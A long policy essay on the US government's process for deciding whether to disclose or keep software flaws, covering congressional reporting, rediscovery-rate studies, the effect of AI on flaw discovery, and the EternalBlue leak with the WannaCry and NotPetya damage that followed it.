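In December 2019, Congress passed a requirement in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 that the Director of National Intelligence send the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified report on the process every year. The report must include how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they disclosed to each maker and how many they exempted, by category. A committee member could subtract the disclosures from the submissions to estimate roughly how many flaws the government had kept.

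The law also required a report on which official in each intelligence agency decides whether a flaw has to go to review. An agency that significantly changes its criteria must tell the committees within 30 days. They should therefore find out if the NSA starts to exempt flaws it used to submit.

The count of exempted flaws covers only those exempted under paragraph 5.4 of the charter, which deals with partner agreements and sensitive operations, so it would probably omit an attack that an agency had classed as misuse of a feature. Senator Ron Wyden's office told Zetter that even the classified reports do not give the committees enough information for proper oversight. An aide said the public does not know, for example, how often the agencies that use flaws outvote those that want them fixed, or how many decisions are appealed.

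The public is entitled to much less information than the committees. Each annual report must include an unclassified appendix with the number of flaws disclosed and the number "known to have been patched", and since March 2022 the Director has had to publish it. According to Zetter, this duty extends back to 2018, but by early 2025 only the appendix for fiscal year 2023 was available, and Wyden's office had published it. No other year's count seems to have come out since.

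The law may explain some of the gaps. If Congress has already received the same information in the annual report that the charter requires, the Director can skip that year's report after notifying the committees. The duty to publish applies only to appendices submitted with the Director's reports, so in such a year there might be nothing to publish. It is not publicly known whether this has happened.

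The one available appendix, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is a single page. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, 29 of them new submissions and 10 reconsidered from earlier years. The 39 is more trustworthy than the NSA's percentage because it is an official count of a defined thing, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the board favours disclosure, since it is consistent with very different disclosure rates. If the board disclosed 91 percent of new submissions, agencies submitted about 32 flaws and the board held back three. If agencies submitted 100, the board held back the other 71 or had not yet decided on them.

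The ten reconsiderations are more informative because they suggest that the yearly reassessment of retained flaws sometimes leads to disclosure, and that the government held at least ten secret flaws when the year began. It is not publicly known how long the government had kept them or what changed in 2023. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, told Zetter that the board must have decided at each earlier review that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. If the board changed its decision because criminals had found the same flaws, that would be useful evidence about how often outsiders find flaws the government is keeping secret.

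The appendix gives no figure for patched flaws because the intelligence community does not collect one. This is strange, since the law requires the number and the charter requires agencies to follow up with vendors. A flaw counts as disclosed even if the vendor ignores it and it remains dangerous.

### Whether the NSA can be a neutral secretariat

Critics wanted to take the job of secretariat away from the NSA before the 2017 charter. Healey reports that Rob Knake and Ari Schwartz, two former National Security Council officials, proposed giving it to the Department of Homeland Security because that department cares more about defence. It is hard for the NSA to be neutral about a review of its own tools. Under the charter, however, the board makes the decisions, not the secretariat.

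This is a good reply to the most serious version of the complaint, because the NSA cannot overrule Commerce by handling the paperwork. But a secretariat can still delay a case or influence the experts' discussions. It also produces the annual report on the process, so anyone checking whether the NSA gets its way too often would have to rely on figures the NSA compiled.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has abused the role. That is only mildly reassuring, since such evidence would mostly be in classified records, but officials from the other agencies would presumably realise if notifications kept arriving late. The NSA also has the practical advantages of staff who understand the flaws and secure systems for storing them. Homeland Security would need both to take over the role, and its own law enforcement branches may want to use some of the flaws.

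On balance the critics are right that another agency should keep the records, but the change would probably affect few decisions. An agency that exempts a flaw does not have to send it to the secretariat, and the FBI withheld the iPhone method from the board without the NSA's involvement.

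## How likely it is that someone else finds a retained flaw

The officials from Commerce and the NSA in the router example disagreed about the chance that criminals would find the flaw within a year. One put it at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent. Researchers call it rediscovery when someone else independently finds a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. The NSA's silence does hospitals almost no harm if nobody else finds the router flaw and it doesn't leak, but if criminals are likely to find it by spring, the hospitals need a patch before then.

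Until 2017, officials had little data on how often someone else finds a retained flaw. Of two studies published that year, one put the rate at about 6 percent a year and the other, after a correction, at about 13 percent.

### Two ways of counting

For their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the records of a group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so the flaws it exploits probably resemble the ones that agencies keep. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and omit another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

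Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each exploit, searching databases, mailing lists and blogs for any sign that the flaw behind it had become public. They counted a flaw as public even if the person who described it had taken it for an ordinary bug. Ablon and Bogart then considered an owner who removes the public flaws from the stockpile once a year. In the median year, 5.76 percent of the flaws had become public since the last clear-out. For an owner who does this every 90 days, the median was 0.87 percent. Over the whole 14 years, about 40 percent of the flaws became public, including eight that BUSBY disclosed itself.

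Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. They looked for traits that would help an owner tell the short-lived flaws from the long-lived ones, such as the type of mistake or whether the program's code was open to the public, and found none that were statistically significant. The sample was small, so such traits may exist. But the result is awkward for the NSA's "nobody but us" (NOBUS) reasoning, which requires officials to pick out the flaws that other people will miss.

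Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied the more serious flaws in software projects' logs of reported flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it before the fix became public, because people have little reason to report it again after that. Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 percent) met this test.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
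|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

Second reports usually came quickly. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of them arrived within a month of the first.

These counts probably miss many rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so the data omit this well-known rediscovery. Criminals and spies also don't report what they find. On the other hand, many of the flaws may have been easy to find, and makers pay rewards, called bounties, that draw many people to the same products. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of its most serious flaws and 28.1 percent of those one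 level down. The flaws an agency most wants may therefore be less likely than average to be found twice.

### Why the rates differ

BUSBY chose flaws that were useful for breaking in, and often found them by methods that bounty hunters don't use. The flaws in *Taking Stock* are the serious ones that somebody reported. This difference alone would make RAND's rate lower than the one in *Taking Stock*.

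The studies also measure different events. RAND's analysts could see a rediscovery only if it became public. If Russian intelligence found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the flaw would still count as undiscovered. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that critics of retention worry most about this kind of discovery. Clary adds that the measured rate could instead be too high, since American agencies and their rivals may look for flaws in different places. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that the public is a weak stand-in for a rival state. Neither study therefore settles Aitel and Tait's point that there is no clear evidence of overlap between American zero-days and those of Russia and China.

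RBS, which maintains a vulnerability database, complained that nobody outside RAND could check the figures because the data are secret. It also noted that RAND probably knew when BUSBY found each flaw but not when the second finder did. If a criminal found a flaw in 2010 and a researcher published it in 2013, RAND's data would give the date as 2013. This objection is a good one, and it means that rediscovery happens sooner than RAND's figures suggest. RBS was less fair in doubting the results because they ranged from under 1 percent to 40 percent, since more flaws will become public in 14 years than in 90 days.

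RAND's own figures are also hard to reconcile. If 5.7 percent of flaws became public each year, half would still be secret after almost 12 years, but Ablon and Bogart estimate that half become public in about five. Their average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of about 13.5 percent, more than twice the headline figure. This may be partly because the 6.9-year estimate uses only 127 of the exploits. It leaves out, for example, flaws in products that nobody maintains any more, which are unlikely to get a patch or much attention. For products still in normal use, 13.5 percent may be the better guide. It is close to the 12.7 percent in *Taking Stock*, though this is partly a coincidence because the two studies count different things.

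People who sell exploits have suggested that flaws last an even shorter time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life at about one year and the maximum at three. Exodus had recently supplied a Firefox flaw, and browser flaws may well have shorter lives than others because browser makers patch often and many people study their code.

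The first version of *Taking Stock*, from July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a blog on security policy, examined the 468 Chrome flaws that the study had counted as rediscovered and found that in most cases Google's automatic testing tools had reported the same crash more than once. The blog put the number of real rediscoveries at perhaps 45, which would make the rate 1.3 percent. It also argued that RAND's 5 percent, unlike 20 percent, fits the "gut feeling" of people who look for flaws.

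In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) conceded that they had relied on the database's own "duplicate" label. They checked the Chrome records by hand, and the revised version has the 195 rediscoveries in the table above. They also withdrew a claim that rediscovery of secret American flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They had no evidence that the NSA's flaws resembled the ones they had studied.

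The blog's count of 45 seems too low because it includes only flaws with a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues describe a flaw without a number that two unconnected people reported ten days apart. The two sides also disagree about whether to count a flaw that both an outsider and Google's tools found. Herr and colleagues count it, which is reasonable because Google and the outsider are different parties. But who the second finder is matters a great deal to an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw. Google would patch it, ending the agency's access without anyone being hacked, whereas a criminal would use it to hurt people. So 10.8 percent may be a fair estimate of how often a serious Chrome flaw has a second finder, but the chance of a dangerous second finder is lower.

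On this evidence, a rediscovery rate of 6 to 13 percent a year seems plausible for a flaw in a product that its maker still maintains. The Commerce official's 20 percent is high for most products but about right for Android. The NSA official's 2 percent is too low unless the flaw is unusually obscure or few of the people likely to find it are hostile.

### From one year to several

Agencies may keep a flaw for much longer than a year. Suppose that the chance of rediscovery in any one year is r. The chance that nobody finds the flaw that year is 1 − r, and the chance that nobody finds it for t years in a row is (1 − r)^t. The chance that somebody finds it within t years is therefore:

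1 − (1 − r)^t

If the chance that someone else finds a retained flaw is 5.7 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 25 percent. At 15 percent a year, the low end of the range that Herr and colleagues first published, the five-year chance is about 56 percent.

If an agency holds 20 flaws and each has a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery within a year, the chance that nobody finds any of them that year is 0.943^20, or about 31 percent, so the chance that somebody finds at least one is about 69 percent.

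| Yearly rate for one flaw | One flaw within 5 years | One flaw within 10 years | At least one of 20 flaws within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 44% | 69% |
| 12.7% | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |

If the board retains 20 flaws, and each has a 5.7 percent chance per year of being found by someone else, it should expect to see about one of them found each year. An official who considers each flaw separately might reasonably think the risk is small.

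The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that r stays the same from year to year and that the discovery of one flaw has no effect on the others. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and people tend to find those first. Suppose that half of an agency's flaws are easy, with a 25 percent chance of rediscovery each year, and half are hard, with a 2 percent chance. Applying the formula to the first-year average of 13.5 percent gives 52 percent over five years. The correct figure is 43 percent, because most of the flaws that survive the first few years are hard ones. A flaw that has stayed secret for six years is therefore probably safer than a new one, provided that nobody has found it and kept quiet.

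Flaws in the same product also tend to be found together. Several researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others "swarm" to that part to look for more. In the extreme case, an agency's 20 flaws are so closely related that outsiders will find either all of them or none. The chance of losing any in a given year is then 5.7 percent instead of 69 percent, but the agency would lose all 20 at once. The average loss is the same in both cases, a little over one flaw a year. An agency with 20 flaws in one brand of router will therefore have more years without losses than the formula predicts, but will occasionally lose many flaws in a single year.

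### When the value exceeds the risk

A simple rule for the coming year is to retain a flaw only if

V > p × H

where V is the value of the intelligence that the agency could not get another way, p is the chance that someone hostile finds the flaw that year, and H is the harm they would do that disclosure would have prevented.

In the router example, break-ins would cost the owners $500 million. Suppose officials agree to value the news of the missile purchase at $40 million. They should keep the flaw only if p is below 8 percent. At RAND's 5.7 percent, the expected harm is $28.5 million, so the NSA should keep the flaw. At the other study's 12.7 percent, the expected harm is $63.5 million, so the NSA should tell the maker.

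The result also depends on who the second finder is. Herr and colleagues assumed, in a thought experiment they later dropped, that half of all rediscovered flaws would be unusable or would go to friendly or neutral finders. On that assumption, 12.7 percent becomes about 6.4 percent, the expected harm falls to about $32 million, and the NSA should keep the flaw after all. H is also smaller if many owners would never install the patch.

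Under the inequality, a low p justifies retention only when H is modest compared with V. For a flaw that could shut down hospitals across the country, H might be $10 billion, so even a 1 percent chance of rediscovery would mean an expected harm of $100 million. Clary took RAND's figures as a sign that the government might be "stockpiling just enough", reasoning that honest officials would rarely vote to disclose if rediscovery were rare, but this does not follow when H is large. RAND's figures also leave out the possibility of a leak, which has to be added to p.

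The rule also has a practical weakness. The agency that wants to keep the flaw receives most of V and is usually the best judge of it, while H falls on hospitals and router owners who don't know that anyone is making the calculation. Even an honest NSA official can give more weight to an intercepted email than to an attack that may never happen.

### When a rival has the same choice

The inequality treats discovery by a second finder as a matter of chance. But a rival state also chooses what to do with the flaws it finds, and its choice affects how much a country gains by disclosing its own. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) studies this problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In its models, states look for flaws in software and either share what they find to protect themselves or keep it for attack.

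A simplified model with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Two rival states use the same router, and each is equally likely to find its flaw first. The state that finds it can either defend, by telling the maker, or stockpile, by keeping the flaw secret. If it defends, both states are safe and neither gains anything. If it stockpiles, it gains 4 points by spying on its rival, and the rival loses 6.

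If both states have a policy of defending, each scores 0. If both stockpile, each gains 4 points half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −1. If one defends while the other stockpiles, the stockpiler averages 2 points and the defender −3. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by stockpiling, whatever its rival does, so both end up at −1 even though each would score 0 if both defended.

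The chance of rediscovery makes keeping a flaw less attractive. Suppose that a state has found a flaw and its rival, which stockpiles, has a chance q of finding it too. Keeping the flaw is then worth 4 − 6q points on average. At q = 20 percent this is 2.8, and the state would keep the flaw until q passed two thirds. With these numbers, rates close to those in the 2017 studies would not persuade a state to disclose. If the gain were 1 point instead of 4, the state would disclose once q passed about 17 percent.

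The example is too simple in several ways. Criminals also look for flaws, and they attack both states. Neither state counts the harm to other countries that use the router. And states don't make these choices as single actors. On this last point, Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, in *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, see a potential conflict of interest in asking the same US intelligence community to break into foreign systems and secure American ones. Suppose the agency in charge counts only a third of its own country's losses. When both states stockpile, the country averages −1, but the agency sees a gain of 4 half the time and a loss of 2 the other half. Its average is +1, so it would be content with a contest that leaves its own country worse off.

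### What AI does to the rate

Both 2017 studies describe people looking for flaws with the help of fairly simple tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is "measurably changing" how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they discover.

*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) compares today's models with Mayhem, an automated system that won a US government hacking contest about a decade ago. Mayhem found nearly 14,000 flaws in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and picked out 250 that were new and most urgent. It needed a specialised supercomputer and a dedicated team, whereas a customer can now rent similar abilities from an AI company. Even before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026, the number of flaws that were both severe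 and easy to exploit had risen by 36 percent in a year.

Healey considers models like Mythos more adept with zero-days but doesn't say how many Mythos has found, and gives figures only for exploits. Anthropic found that an early version, Mythos Preview, took a few hours and well under $20,000 to produce eight different exploits from flaws that were already known. For comparison, BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

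Finding more flaws raises the chance of rediscovery only if discoveries grow faster than the pool of discoverable flaws. Suppose that a product contains 10,000 discoverable flaws and that outsiders find 570 of them a year at random. The chance that they find any particular flaw within a year, r, is then 5.7 percent. If AI lets them find 5,700 a year, r rises to 57 percent. But if AI also exposes 90,000 flaws that were previously too obscure for anyone to find, the 5,700 discoveries are spread over 100,000 flaws and r returns to 5.7 percent.

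The second case is possible, but r has probably risen for the flaws that agencies hold. Skilled people found the existing ones without much help from AI, so a good model should be able to find many of them too. People who use the same model are also likely to find the same flaws, as when an NSA analyst and a criminal both use a popular model to search the router's code. NOBUS is very hard to defend for a flaw that an agency finds with a model anyone can rent.

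The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that governments could run short of exploits, because technology companies could use AI to search their own products continuously and patch flaws before anyone uses them (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Rob Joyce, who ran the VEP when the White House published the charter, expects a "cleansing forest fire" of old software. Healey suggests that a new generation of software could follow, with all its flaws found and fixed.

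The opposing argument is that agencies can use AI too. If a flaw lasts eight months instead of seven years, but a model can find a replacement over a weekend, an agency's ability to break into systems may hardly change. Healey expects AI-driven defence to miss many home routers, medical devices and industrial machines. Organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch, while attackers now start using a newly disclosed flaw within about three hours. An agency could therefore keep exploiting many systems long after the maker had fixed the flaw.

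Both arguments can be right. The size of a steady stockpile is roughly the number of flaws added each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. An agency that adds 10 flaws a year and keeps each for seven years holds about 70. If it adds 100 a year and each lasts 0.7 years, it still holds about 70. But if the flaws stop being useful because outsiders rediscover them, outsiders now find 100 a year instead of 10, and each time a criminal may find the flaw before the maker does. The agency could truthfully report that its stockpile had not grown even though the danger to everyone else had increased tenfold.

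An agency also has less reason to keep a particular flaw if it can easily find a replacement, because V in the inequality includes only what the agency could not get another way. If it can find another way into the weapons-buying agency's network by Monday, the router flaw is worth little more than the weekend of searching it saves. With p higher and V lower, more flaws should fail the test.

The best reply is that H may fall too. Ablon and Bogart note that a low rate of rediscovery could mean that software is full of flaws, in which case fixing one protects people only modestly because attackers can use another. Experts have long disagreed about how common flaws are. Schneier has argued that they are plentiful, while the security specialist Dan Geer thought them scarce enough for the US government to buy most of them. If Schneier is right, and AI gives criminals as many flaws as they want,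 reporting one more to the router's maker will protect few hospitals.

That reply is convincing for an old router whose maker has stopped issuing patches. It is much weaker for browsers and phones, which install updates automatically and whose makers can use AI to remove flaws in bulk. Each disclosure brings these makers closer to fixing all the flaws in their products, and the agency can expect to lose its access soon even if it keeps the flaw secret.

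## What happened when a retained flaw leaked: EternalBlue

An agency can lose control of a secret flaw even if nobody rediscovers it, because someone can steal the agency's tools. The best-known case is EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA wrote for a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used for five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within eleven weeks, other attackers had used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, which together caused billions of dollars of damage.

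### Why the flaw was so dangerous

Windows computers share files through a service that listens for messages from the network. The service mishandled certain messages, so an attacker could send a carefully built one that made the computer run the attacker's commands. The computer only had to be switched on, unpatched and reachable over the network. The attacker didn't need a password, and nobody had to open an attachment or click on a link.

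A flaw like this is ideal for a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Once a worm controls one computer, it can send the same message to every other computer it can reach, and each newly infected computer does the same. If every infected computer takes over one more every ten minutes, a single infection becomes 64 after an hour and about 4,000 after two. A firewall can stop such messages from arriving over the internet, but usually not from an infected laptop on the same local network.

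### From the NSA to the Shadow Brokers

A few days after WannaCry, the Washington Post published an account of EternalBlue drawing on former NSA officials. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency had used the exploit for five years, and one former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". The staff also knew the danger. Another former employee said that if a target discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". According to SC Magazine, some staff wanted to tell Microsoft, but the agency kept the flaw secret.

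It isn't publicly known whether the NSA submitted the flaw for review under the 2010 policy. Agencies barely used that review process at the time, so the NSA alone probably made the first decision to keep the flaw secret.

The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016, when they released samples of their hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder, according to *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec. The tools belonged to what researchers call the Equation Group, which they believe to be the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. The public still does not know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. The Shadow Brokers also seem to have known about the unit's people. When the security trainer Jake Williams blogged about them, they replied on Twitter that he had once worked for the unit. This was true, and Williams had not made it public,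 according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

NSA officials privately warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and the warning led to the patch of March 2017 (Goodin, *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*). The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on 14 April (CERT-EU, 2019).

| Date | Event | Days since the patch |
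|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | The NSA starts using EternalBlue | – |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers appear | – |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues the patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 |

Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticises the agency for telling Microsoft about the flaw only when it could no longer prevent its release, which fits the reported order of events. The late warning still did a lot of good, because without it EternalBlue would have been a zero-day when the Shadow Brokers published it, and WannaCry could have infected even fully updated computers.

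The date of the NSA's warning to Microsoft is unknown. If the NSA suspected in August 2016 that the thieves had EternalBlue, it may have left Windows users exposed for months longer than necessary. If it found out only in early 2017, it acted fairly quickly, since Microsoft also needed time to write and test the patch.

### The two attacks

WannaCry was ransomware, like the program that REvil used against Kaseya's customers. It began to spread on Friday 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending. Before locking a computer, the program tried to contact a web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address that evening, which worked as a kill switch. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

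The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, although the NHS wasn't its target. It locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 had trouble mainly because they shut down systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. Some staff went back to pen and paper, and five hospitals had to divert ambulances.

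NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, Russian intelligence officers had broken into the servers of M.E.Doc, a maker of accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses use, and sent the malware out as an update. Inside a network, NotPetya used EternalBlue to infect unpatched machines and a tool called Mimikatz to read passwords from an infected computer's memory, which it then used to log in to others. It could therefore infect a whole office of patched computers with passwords taken from a single unpatched one. The White House blamed the Russian military in February 2018 and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

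### How good the damage estimates are

Estimates of how many computers WannaCry infected range from 200,000 (National Audit Office) to more than 300,000 (SC Magazine). Both are approximate, since nobody could inspect the machines and all the computers in an office may share one internet address. The number of affected NHS trusts comes from the trusts' own reports and from officials' analysis of internet traffic, so it may be too low.

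The cost to the NHS is the best-studied part of the damage, but estimates of it vary widely. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put it at £92 million. Officials assumed that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of NHS care for a week, which came to £19 million. They added £0.5 million for IT support during the attack, assuming that each of the 80 trusts needed a specialist for five days. The other £72 million, more than three quarters of the total, was for restoring data and systems afterwards. Officials estimated this from the size of each organisation and how badly the attack had disrupted it, because they had only a few anecdotal reports of actual costs.

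Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records instead. They found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day than uninfected ones during the week of the attack. They valued the lost work at £5.9 million, with a margin of error from £3.6 million to £8.2 million. This leaves out family doctors and all IT costs, so it should be compared with the department's £19 million for lost care. The lower figure is more trustworthy for hospitals because it is based on their recorded activity that week. The same records showed no rise in deaths in emergency departments, though Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm to patients.

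The widely quoted figure of 19,000 cancelled appointments is also mostly an extrapolation. NHS England counted 6,912 cancellations and scaled that number up using the normal ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. Ghafur and colleagues found about 13,500 extra outpatient cancellations at the infected trusts.

The global figures are even weaker. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of how people arrive at such numbers, traces the usual estimate for WannaCry, $4 billion, to Cyence, a company that models cyber risk. Other publications have repeated it so often that it looks better supported than it is. Two researchers at the security company Check Point put the damage at only "hundreds of millions of dollars".

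The $10 billion figure for NotPetya came from the White House, and the press spread it. Johansmeyer considers it the most credible estimate available and notes that three of the five published figures lie between $8 billion and $10 billion. But the $8 billion figure was Johansmeyer's own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. The two figures outside that range are the ends of a RAND estimate, $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer dismisses them as outliers. That dismissal seems hasty, because a wide range may accurately reflect how little anyone knows, and agreement among the other estimates means little if they share a source.

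Some individual losses are better documented. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The article also cites the security company ESET's claim that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infected computers, since 80 percent of $10 billion would have been about 7 percent of Ukraine's annual output. It is also unknown how much of NotPetya's damage depended on EternalBlue and how much on stolen passwords.

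### Who was to blame

Fortune (2017) reported that two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the US government for "stockpiling" flaws that it often cannot protect. In the Microsoft blog post *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the leak to the theft of some of the US military's Tomahawk missiles. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them.

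The missile comparison understates the problem in one respect, because anyone who obtains an exploit can copy it and use it repeatedly, while a missile can be fired only once. But the NSA could help Microsoft make EternalBlue useless on every computer that installed the patch, and an army has no comparable way to disable a stolen missile.

Microsoft also had some responsibility, because it wrote the faulty code and had stopped issuing patches for Windows XP, an older version that some hospitals still used. Smith accepted that his company had "the first responsibility" to address such attacks. Microsoft released an XP patch immediately after WannaCry, and doing so earlier might have protected some of the hospitals' XP machines. An earlier patch would probably have made little difference to the NHS, however, because most of its infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available.

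Unnamed NSA officials defended EternalBlue as necessary for gathering foreign intelligence. Outsiders can't check this claim, and it comes from people with an interest in defending the programme. It may well be true, though, and intelligence described as "unreal" could justify a large risk. NSA staff also feared that the flaw could harm the whole Department of Defense. By their own account, then, both the value of keeping the flaw and the harm it could do were very large.

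The NSA's defenders can also say that a patch was available 59 days before WannaCry. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install it, and any trust that ignored both bears some of the blame for its infection. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and that properly managed firewalls would have protected even those.

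But this doesn't settle whether earlier disclosure would have reduced the harm. Owners had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry struck, and would have had four years or more if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012. Suppose that a million computers have the flaw, that owners patch 60 percent of them within 59 days, and that they patch or replace half the remaining machines each year after that. Then 400,000 computers are still vulnerable if WannaCry strikes after 59 days, but only 25,000 if it strikes four years later.

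The numbers are invented, but there are two reasons to think the real difference could have been large. Microsoft still supported Windows XP in 2012, so a patch then would have covered machines that had no protection in 2017. A worm that searches at random also spreads more slowly when fewer computers are vulnerable. With a sixteenth as many, as in the example, each infected machine would take about 16 times as long to find the next. The researcher activated the kill switch on the first evening, so a slower worm would have infected far fewer computers before then. NHS England thinks timing mattered in the actual attack too, since 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in two regions that WannaCry reached early in the day.

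Earlier disclosure would probably have prevented much of WannaCry's damage, but less of NotPetya's, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords. The best objection is that a patch in 2012 would have shown attackers where the flaw was, and they could have attacked owners who were slow to install it. But they would have had to write a reliable exploit themselves, whereas in 2017 they could download one that the NSA had refined for years. Some machines would have remained vulnerable anyway. Hospitals had MRI scanners with Windows XP built in, which only the manufacturer could update.

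In 2014, Michael Daniel asked whether an agency could use a flaw for a short time and then disclose it. If the NSA had used EternalBlue for two years and then told Microsoft, it would still have gained some of the intelligence, and Windows users would have had about three years to install the patch.

The NSA could also have helped more in the last two months. According to Goodin, its officials didn't tell the public how serious the flaw was. Hospital technicians with dozens of updates to test therefore couldn't have known, until 14 April, that thieves had a finished exploit for the flaw that one of them fixed. The risk that a public warning might help attackers find the flaw was a much weaker reason for silence once the patch was out, because attackers could study the patch.

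### Chinese groups had NSA tools before the leak

The NSA's NOBUS reasoning was already failing before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec found that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had been using a version of an NSA tool since 31 March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 release. Researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. Buckeye's first known use of the tool was against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

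The tool was DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an attacker install further software on a computer after breaking in. To deliver it, Buckeye wrote its own exploit, which combined two flaws in Windows file sharing. One was a zero-day that Symantec reported to Microsoft in 2018. The NSA had also been exploiting the other, with its EternalRomance and EternalSynergy tools, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2017. A rival was therefore using a flaw closely related to EternalBlue's while the NSA was keeping it secret. This doesn't prove that China had EternalBlue itself, which Symantec did not find Buckeye using.

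Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the tool. It thinks the group may have recorded network traffic during an NSA attack and built its own version from what it captured. Buckeye never used the software that the NSA used to manage its tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the NSA's toolkit. There is less technical evidence that the tool came from a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider. If Symantec is right, the NSA exposed the flaw by using it. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) points out the danger that others could then learn it from Buckeye in the same way.

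*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) describes a second case. Itkin and Cohen, who worked for Check Point, were studying an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, another Chinese group. The exploit lets an attacker with limited access to a computer take full control of it, using a different Windows flaw from EternalBlue's. When they searched for other programs with the same unusual table of settings, they found NSA files from 2013 that the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

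Two teams that found the same flaw independently would be very unlikely to write the same table. The Chinese version also collected details about Windows that it never used, as code copied from a larger toolkit might. Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the NSA's actual files, copied the exploit in 2014 and used it from at least 2015. It stayed in use until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The defence company Lockheed Martin had caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 had used it against an American target. The matching table and unused details are stronger evidence than Symantec's that someone copied NSA code, because Buckeye may have had only recorded traffic.

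### What a rediscovery rate leaves out

Neither of the 2017 rediscovery studies measured how often retained flaws leak. That risk depends on how the agency handles its tools, including how many people can access them, how well it guards them and how often it uses them against targets who may be recording. Even a very obscure flaw with almost no chance of being rediscovered can leak.

Leaks also do a different kind of damage from rediscovery. Someone who rediscovers a flaw usually learns of only that one and still has to write an exploit, whereas the Shadow Brokers released a collection of finished tools to everyone at once.

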